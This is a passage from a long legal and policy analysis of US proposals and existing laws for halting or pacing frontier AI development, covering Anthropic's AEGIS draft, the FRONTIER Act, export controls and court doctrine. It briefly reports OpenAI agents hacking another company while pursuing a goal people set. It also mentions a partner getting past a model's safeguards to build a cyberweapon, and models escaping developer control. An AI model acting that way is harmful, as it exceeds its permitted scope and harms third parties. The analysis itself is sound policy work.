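Anthropic has drafted its own bill, the AEGIS Act, which would make a halt harder to obtain. The company circulated the draft privately, and Politico reported on it in October 2026. According to Business Today, the government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

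Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them directly, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

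The June policy framework on which Anthropic based the draft covers only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, argued that the draft would leave the public less protected than it is now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, published Calvin's criticism and several others in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin objected that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to its view. The draft also tells the judge to consider the harm to the developer, with no matching instruction on the other side. It also appears to stop states from suspending a model to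 protect their own residents.

That last point matters even though no state law on frontier AI contains a shutdown provision, because state courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop doing harm. Eight states are already suing OpenAI for an order barring further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, as Mowshowitz noted in a second article, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

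The same article reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wrote that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a meaningful legal standard protects it from abuse, but that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino also promised to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

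Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with workplace hazards fails because some AI accidents would be irreversible, and that the government should therefore be able to stop a model before arguing about it. FRONTIER comes closer to this than AEGIS, because one cabinet member's preliminary view is enough for a halt. Under AEGIS, that official would have to convince an independent judge that the case meets a demanding test.

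Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected to the threshold because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that made fraud easier. Cimino answered that the threshold's figures come from California law, that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, and that it is probably time to reconsider the figures anyway. The California precedent supports the figures less than it seems to, because California uses them to determine which risks a company has to plan for and report on, whereas AEGIS uses them to determine when the government may intervene. FRONTIER uses the figures as AEGIS does, so the objection applies to it too.

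Charlie Bullock of LawAI was less critical than Calvin and called the draft "pretty reasonable". Bullock found it weaker than FRONTIER on emergency powers and the regulator's ability to make rules, but better on evaluators' access to information. Its evaluators would also work on an ongoing basis. But the government would not license them, and Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

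All of this came from a company that would have to obey the law it drafted. Its chief executive called for slower development in September and a compulsory wait between models in November, but the October draft contained no pace limit. Cimino said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legal language. That explanation is partly convincing, because a model with "significantly greater capabilities" is much harder to define in a bill than a wait of "60 days".

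The override of state law is harder to explain. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, pointed out that Anthropic's June framework opposed this unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores considers the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state law. A company can sincerely want strict rules and still offer Congress something milder that it thinks can pass. But a legislator who asks what Anthropic would accept can now point to a draft that contains no ceiling.

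### Leaving it to the companies

Within two days of the September calls for a slowdown, Trump rejected them. WLRN reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also argues that the United States cannot let China take the lead.

Later that month Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It relies mainly on measures such as internal and external audits but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House met the companies again on December 3. Its statement, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), gives them until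 the end of December to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for internal controls.

An accord has advantages over a statute. The companies agreed to it within weeks of the first calls for a slowdown, while Congress has passed nothing, and they can change its terms as soon as the technology changes. But Trump describes it as "morally binding", so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff responds that there is "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem". The accord cannot stop a company from spending less time on safety than its rivals.

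As for the hoax claim, Trump's own administration has treated some models as dangerous. In June it restricted two of Anthropic's models over concerns about cyberattacks. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as putting the administration's current approach into law. If that is right, the practical choice may be between informal and statutory control, with no control at all less likely.

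### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, makes a similar charge of "moat digging". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Established companies can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand months of delay, but newcomers often can't. A strict rule may therefore protect the established companies, which may also object to it least.

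How much a growth limit protects leading companies from newcomers depends on how the legislature writes it. Suppose each developer may increase its own largest training run by 0.5 OOM, or about 3.2-fold, a year. If a leading company starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a newcomer starts at 10²⁵, and both grow as fast as the law allows, the newcomer would need four years to reach 10²⁷. By then the leader would be at 10²⁹, still a hundred times ahead.

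A single ceiling for everybody has nearly the opposite effect. If nobody may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader has to stop there and newcomers can catch up. A waiting period on frontier models likewise burdens only the leading companies. This is the best reply to Sacks, but it does not fully solve the problem, because a newcomer that caught up could not then overtake the leader by training a larger model.

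Trump's argument is also hard to reconcile with the capture argument. If strong regulation would bankrupt the companies that ask for it, they are not asking for it in order to increase their profits. They might expect a weak version to pass, and AEGIS gives that suspicion some support because it would replace some state rules, let companies pay their own evaluators and make halts hard to obtain. AEGIS is considerably stronger evidence of an industry shaping the law for its own benefit than Amodei's request for a wait that would delay Anthropic's own next model.

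Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. FRONTIER requires continuing outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill's supporters argue in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying its coverage to large investments spares "smaller innovators" unnecessary paperwork. The regulator could raise but not lower these figures and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. That protects small developers, but it would also stop the regulator from covering a dangerous model that needed less compute because of better algorithms.

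### Regulating uses or companies

Another objection is that the law should target harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In 2024, when California was debating SB 1047, the Stanford professor Andrew Ng complained that the bill tried to regulate a general-purpose technology and that developers could hardly know what it required of them (Myrow, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*). The same model can help a chemistry teacher plan a lesson and help someone else make a poison. On this view, the law should punish the poisoner and not restrict the model, just as it punishes telephone fraud without limiting what telephones can do.

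The Hugging Face attack is the best answer to Ng's argument, though it does not entirely defeat it. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to hack another company, so a law that covered only users' misconduct would have had no user to punish. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* notes that some researchers dislike calling the agents "rogue" because they were pursuing a goal that people had set. Even without a limit on models, a court could hold OpenAI responsible for setting that goal and failing to contain the agents. But liability applies mostly after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei fears.

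A more promising alternative is to regulate the companies. The law would identify them by what they earn or spend and examine how they manage risk across all their models, including ones they never release. Regulators would not have to guess which model will be dangerous, and the rule would not become obsolete when an algorithm cuts the compute a model needs. FRONTIER does some of this, since its evaluators would review a very large developer's governance and risk monitoring as well as the safeguards on its models. But nobody can tell from a company's good management whether its next model is safe to build. Regulating companies can make a halt order better informed, but it limits growth only if somebody has the authority to refuse them permission to proceed.

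### A switch over the industry

Some opponents worry more about the officials than about the companies. Anyone who can turn off a frontier model can threaten its developer, and a president could use that threat against a company that had criticized the government or refused it a service. Because emergency powers would be the easiest to abuse, Bullock thought even people who take AI risk seriously might have reason to want them weaker.

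This is a practical concern. In June 2026, the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company blocked all users to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had forced the shutdown without public explanation. The restrictions lasted from June 12 to June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

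Yet the same episode supports a statute. The government already had a way to restrict models, and no law written for AI required it to publish its reasons or to release the models after a fixed time. FRONTIER would require both for a final order. It would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any restriction that ignored the procedure. However, an official who gave another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, could argue that the procedure did not apply. AEGIS seems to leave a similar gap, since Cimino says it does not replace export controls or other national security powers.

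The fear that officials would misuse a power to shut down AI development is a better argument against halt powers than against a ceiling. If Congress wrote one compute limit or waiting period into the statute for every frontier developer, officials could not easily single out a company they disliked. That protection would disappear if the law let them grant exemptions or change the requirement at will.

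### Who could stop what

Three other proposals would give the power to different bodies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department could also order a temporary slowdown, according to Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (2026). The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review the most powerful models for 30 days before release, extendable once by another 30 days. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*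 (2026).

Congress could not simply pass all of these together. The July version of FRONTIER, for instance, would bar Homeland Security from stopping a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless the other law expressly provided for it.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop | Showing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS draft | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Development, release or internal use | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes; no adequate alternative |
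| FRONTIER Act, July | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use | Imminent risk on the same scale, from a longer list of causes; a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act, December | Federal government | Dangerous models | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government | Release | None; the developer needs approval first |
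| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Operation of a model | Threat of catastrophic harm |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, during its review | Release, for 30 or 60 days | None; every covered model waits |
| Senate draft | Federal government | Unsafe models | That the model is unsafe |
| September accord | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable |

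## Whether existing US law already allows a limit

If the government can already limit AI growth under existing law, supporters of a limit do not have to wait for Congress. The AI Futures Project believes the federal government could already require companies to slow down. Its proposal names only one statute, the Defense Production Act, and only as a possible way to control the supply of compute.

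John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took nearly the opposite view in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Villasenor found no federal or state body with clear legal authority to order one, and predicted an immediate court challenge to any moratorium.

The most thorough search for such authority is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written around 2024 by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI concluded that the government could not track and license frontier AI without new legislation, but that several existing statutes could support parts of that work. A few of them come closer to allowing a growth limit than Villasenor's article suggests.

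### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the president direct industry during the Korean War, and has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense" since. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft stopgap spending bill to extend it to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still using the act's funds in late October. The act is therefore almost certainly in force, but most of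 it is due to expire in six days. A House bill would renew it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company fill defence orders before its other orders, which could indirectly slow an AI developer. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for 30% of a company's computing capacity, a training run that takes 60 days at full capacity would take about 86. But the Pentagon would have to want the compute and pay for it, and a contract that left the chips idle would be hard to justify as a defence order.

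The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence, which comes closer to a growth limit. The Commerce Department could ration AI chips, for example by letting each frontier developer increase its stock by no more than 50% in a year. LawAI suggests reserving scarce chips for companies that meet licensing requirements. Even under rationing, a developer could double the FLOP in a training run by using the same chips for twice as long.

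LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I, and no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic, officials used only priority orders, mostly to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's post objected that Congress wrote the act to make factories produce more, so an order to make data centres produce less would reverse its purpose.

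That objection goes too far, since in 1951 the government banned the manufacture of colour television sets for the public to save materials for the war. But that ban was meant to supply the military, whereas a safety limit on AI would leave chips unused that the military may not want. The findings the act requires also fit a shortage much better than a dangerous technology. Before controlling the civilian market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce, that national defence depends on it, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without serious disruption.

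Other parts of the act are narrower or depend on consent. Section 705 lets the government collect information from companies, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 apparently relied on it to require developers to report on large training runs. Section 705 can support a reporting threshold but not a cap.

The act's provision for voluntary agreements, section 708, suits pacing well. If the president approves an agreement among competitors, they have a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry it out. LawAI's examples of such agreements include one on how fast training runs may grow. Trump invoked the provision in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among the few parts of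 the act that do not expire.

So companies that say antitrust law stops them from slowing down together may already have a lawful way to do it, if the president agrees. But section 708 does not let the government force a company to join, and one large developer that stayed out could undo the arrangement.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

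Executive Order 14110 relied on IEEPA for its plan to check the identities of American cloud companies' foreign customers, so the government could see who was buying enough compute to train a powerful model. LawAI thinks a president might also be able to use IEEPA to require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. By the same logic, a president could try to forbid foreign sales by any developer whose compute had grown too fast.

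But a company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips, for American customers, is not obviously dealing in foreign property. The government might point to the company's foreign shareholders, but it would still have to identify a foreign threat, and an American model that escapes its American developer's control is not a foreign threat. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and lawyers disagree about whether model weights qualify.

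Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in a national emergency. LawAI thinks the definition of these devices could arguably cover most data centres. However, the definition refers to devices suitable for use as navigational aids, and no president has ever used the section. At best, it would let the government switch computers off, but it would not provide a schedule for how fast their number may grow.

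### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The injury need not have happened yet, so the commission could at least argue that training a dangerous model without safeguards is unfair.

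The FTC's data security cases show how this might work. The agency sued companies that had protected customers' data badly, and most agreed to improve their security and accept outside audits. It has also reached settlements that required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. An AI developer could similarly settle a case by promising not to exceed a certain size of training run until it improved its safeguards. That would be a level cap, but it would cover only one company, which would have to agree to it or lose in court.

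The FTC could also use the rule against deception if Anthropic secretly broke its promise of a 14-day wait, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Anthropic could avoid the charge by announcing a change of policy first.

Villasenor thought an FTC moratorium would be ironic, because the agency exists partly to protect competition and a moratorium would make companies stop and restart together. That objection applies less to the commission's separate power over unfair practices. The larger problem is that an industry-wide growth limit would have to be justified by injury to consumers, while its supporters mostly fear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. LawAI rates the FTC Act as unlikely to support licensing, and the chairman's complaint about "moat digging" suggests that the commission has little interest in trying.

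### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its most immediate power over AI. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence to export controlled items, including software and technical information. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

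The bureau can act quickly. When Nvidia redesigned its best AI chips to avoid the restrictions of October 2022, the bureau banned the new versions a year later and put the rule into effect within days. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without a public rulemaking. Congress exempted most decisions under this act from the ordinary statutes on public comment and judicial review, so a company has fewer grounds to sue.

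US export controls on chips already work somewhat like a growth limit on Chinese developers, because they restrict the hardware available for training. They have no such effect on American developers, because moving a chip within the United States is not an export.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government used this power on an American developer's models, ten days after Trump signed an executive order that expressly did not authorize any mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive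 Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the May draft had allowed 90 days, and that Trump postponed signing it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it.

That sentence protected developers less than it seemed to, because it limited only what officials could do under the order's own provisions on frontier models, and another clause preserved every power that agencies had under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the scheme was voluntary in form but still created a substantial system for reviewing models, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency.

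On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

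The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. In the government's version, as Sacks described it, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

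The "is informed" letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two provisions that did not fit the order well. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians. The other lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

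Whether Commerce had the authority depends largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or code.

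Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can extract some of the technology by training their own models on many of those answers, a process called distillation. But according to the essay, engineers can also reconstruct source code from the finished version of an ordinary program, with effort, and the regulations still do not treat that version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. However, the letter named the models, not any category of answers. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the existing controls already covered such access.

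Critics objected to the secrecy as much as to the legal theory. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips but never so broadly, and that nobody had explained why it singled out Anthropic. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. A week later, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison 2026), so a court had little time to decide whether they were lawful.

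On August 3, five Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach", according to MeriTalk. They said OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials, and they asked for a framework set by statute.

The suspension showed that the government can take a leading model off the market in an evening, but it did not limit growth. The letter applied to two finished models and set no ceiling on FLOP or capability, so Anthropic's American staff could have started a training run ten times as large the next day.

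Losing foreign researchers' access would slow a developer somewhat, and controls on the weights might slow it for longer. But the delay would depend on the nationality of the staff, not on how powerful the next model was. Commerce could also try to make a developer accept a compute limit in return for an export licence. But the developer could instead give up its foreign customers, at great expense, and train whatever it liked in the US.

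### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic had already been in court over a different use of government power, the Pentagon's February 2026 decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. That label is meant to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive government systems. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

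In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

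The rulings concern different laws and objections, so they conflict less than they seem to. They suggest that judges may accept a doubtful judgement about security when Congress has clearly given officials the power to make it, but will still look for a forbidden motive. That would help a regulator whose power is explicit in a statute, but not one relying on a statute about something else.

A designation affects what the government and its suppliers buy, but does not stop anyone from training a model. A president could use purchasing more directly by requiring AI contractors to follow a growth schedule. LawAI believes courts would probably uphold safety conditions in federal contracts, because courts require only a reasonably close connection between the conditions and economical and efficient purchasing. It also thinks the government could bar contractors from dealing with companies that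 ignored the conditions. A limit on how fast a company may grow is harder to connect with efficient purchasing than a security test for the product, and a developer with enough private customers could decline the contract.

### New uses of old statutes

The major questions doctrine is the largest legal obstacle to finding a growth limit in these statutes. Its leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), involved something close to a cap. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually read this as cleaner equipment or more efficient operation at each plant. In 2015 it decided that the best system included shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power, and it set limits that coal plants could not meet by improving their equipment alone.

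The word "system" could have that meaning, but six of the nine justices held that a plausible reading was not enough. The agency needed clear authorization from Congress because it was newly claiming the power to restructure a national industry under an old and little-used provision. The Court also gave weight to Congress's repeated refusal to enact similar schemes.

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country under IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" importation. The Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. It reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that Congress mentions tariffs expressly when it delegates power over them.

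The Court's tariff ruling decided less than people often claim when they cite it against pacing. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. They also wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but that part does not bind lower courts because it lacked a majority. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to reject the tariffs, and the three dissenters thought IEEPA clearly allowed them.

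The holding has little bearing on a compute cap, since a cap is not a tax and "prohibit" describes it fairly well. The bigger problem is that IEEPA requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. The dissenters would also lack a foreign-affairs reason to trust the president on a purely domestic limit on AI, and all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia*.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Owners of herring boats had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not clearly say who should pay. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges now decide where that discretion ends.

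### A compute cap in court

Suppose Congress renews the Defense Production Act, and in January 2027 the Commerce Department, with the president's approval, bars frontier developers from increasing the compute of their largest training run by more than 0.5 orders of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. A company whose largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP wants to train a model with 10²⁸, and sues.

The government's best argument is that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate facilities as he thinks necessary, and that a data centre is a facility. In *Learning Resources* the Court distinguished a 1976 decision that had upheld fees on imported oil, partly because the statute in that case allowed the president to act "as he deems necessary". The Defense Production Act has a comparable phrase, which IEEPA's list of powers lacks, so it is a stronger basis for a cap than IEEPA and a much stronger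 one than the FTC Act.

The company would answer that the rule allocates nothing. It would keep its data centres and serve the same customers, and no chips would move to the military or anyone else. The government would only be forbidding one kind of calculation above a certain size. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer to the department on whether that counts as allocation, and the company's reading is the more natural one.

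Even if the judge found the text ambiguous, the company would probably win under the major questions doctrine. The rule would apply a power unused since the Cold War to one of the country's largest industries, for a purpose Congress never mentioned. Several bills now before Congress would create new federal powers over frontier AI, but none has passed. The company's lawyers would surely cite these bills as evidence that Congress does not think it has already granted the power to set a growth limit.

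Export controls or defence powers would much more plausibly support a narrower order, such as a brief restriction on access to a particular model after intelligence agencies found that a foreign government was about to steal it. However, this would be a halt order rather than a growth limit.

Villasenor was right about the law, and later rulings have strengthened his position. The AI Futures Project has a better case about what the government could do in practice. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours while disputing the reasons for it, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may well obey an order it could defeat in court. But a growth limit has to last for years. Each month of delay would give some developer a stronger reason to sue, and a judge could suspend the rule during the case.

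### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits bypassed regulators and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

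California's unfair competition law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets a court order a company to stop. The plaintiffs don't have to show that an agency has authority over AI, so neither *West Virginia* nor *Loper Bright* directly blocks their suit. But they must show that the practice caused them to lose money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a threat to its mission.

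Persuading a judge to stop the industry will be much harder. California courts may decline to apply this law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, and they cannot use it to forbid conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The companies will probably point to SB 53, which regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without banning them. The nonprofits can reply that requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not permit it to build whatever the plan describes. That reply seems sound, since SB 53 nowhere declares such training lawful.

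The executives' warnings are awkward for the defendants, but a prediction that AI could be catastrophic does not prove that a particular company's next training run is unfair. The court would also need a definition of "most advanced" precise enough for engineers to follow, and someone to check compliance. Any injunction would bind only the five defendants, so other developers could continue.

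## Whether Congress could give the power to a narrow agency, tribunal or industry body

Existing statutes almost certainly don't authorize a growth limit, so Congress would have to pass a new one. Granting the power in plain words would go a long way towards satisfying the major questions doctrine. Congress would still have to decide how much discretion over the limit to delegate, and to whom. The Constitution lets Congress delegate broadly but puts tighter restrictions on who may receive the power.

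### What Congress has to decide itself

Article I of the constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and courts infer that Congress cannot give that power away. But no statute can settle every detail, so courts let Congress leave some decisions to others if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. This test dates from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the president to adjust tariffs, by up to half, to equalize the costs of producing goods at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer objected that only Congress could set a tariff. The Supreme Court upheld the duty because Congress had given the president such a principle.

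The Court has found this principle missing only twice, both times in 1935 in provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act. One provision let the president ban certain shipments of oil without setting any standard for when or why he should. Another let him turn "codes of fair competition", which trade groups wrote for their own industries, into criminal law. The code for New York's poultry trade, for example, forbade buyers to pick out individual chickens (Bull 2025, *The Once and Future Legislature*).

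Nine years later, in *Yakus v. United States*, the Court upheld a wartime statute that came much closer to an industry-wide ceiling. It let a Price Administrator set maximum prices across most of the economy. The prices had to be "generally fair and equitable" in the administrator's judgement, serve purposes listed in the act, and take account of prices in the first half of October 1941. Prosecutors had charged Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, with selling beef above the maximum. The Court held that Congress had given enough guidance, because a judge could tell whether the administrator had followed it. *Yakus* helps supporters of a ceiling, since the limits covered whole industries and breaking them was a crime. But it is a wartime case, and the administrator had real prices to start from.

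The Supreme Court gave the current reading in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share every quarter, and it was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. The statute sets no maximum and requires only that the payments be "sufficient". The challengers argued that Congress must supply a number, or something equivalent, whenever it lets an agency raise money.

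Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that a number is neither necessary nor enough, since a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number and still let the agency do as it liked. She read the word "sufficient" as setting a ceiling as well as a floor, because someone who asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people does not expect 500 boxes of pizza. Congress had also specified whom the fund should help and the criteria for deciding which services qualified. The FCC could update the list of services as technology changed if it followed those criteria.

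Congress would have to give an agency more guidance for a growth limit than for a minor technical rule. The Supreme Court has repeated that Congress must provide more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the entire national economy than when they define a term such as "country grain elevator".

### Three ways to write the clause

Suppose Congress is choosing between three invented clauses:

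- **A fixed schedule:** "In 2028 no developer may use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run. The limit rises by 0.5 OOM each year."
- **A safety formula:** "Each year the agency shall set the highest growth rate, up to 0.5 OOM, at which approved tests can detect the dangerous capabilities listed in this act and developers can contain models that have them."
- **An open clause:** "The agency shall set such limit as it thinks safe."

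The fixed schedule would raise no serious delegation problem, because Congress would have decided the limit for every year and the agency would only measure and enforce. Getting Congress to write the schedule would be difficult. Bull, whose report for the Pacific Legal Foundation argues for stricter limits on delegation, concedes that Congress almost never sets standards that depend on technical fact-finding. A statute that limited lead in drinking water to 15 micrograms per litre, for example, would be rare. Congress would also have to vote again if a new algorithm made the schedule pointless.

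Adding a number to a vague clause would not have the same effect. If the agency could choose "any limit up to 10³⁰ FLOP", it could allow a training run a thousand times larger than 10²⁷ FLOP or prohibit almost all training. Like the $5 trillion law, this clause would need criteria from elsewhere in the statute.

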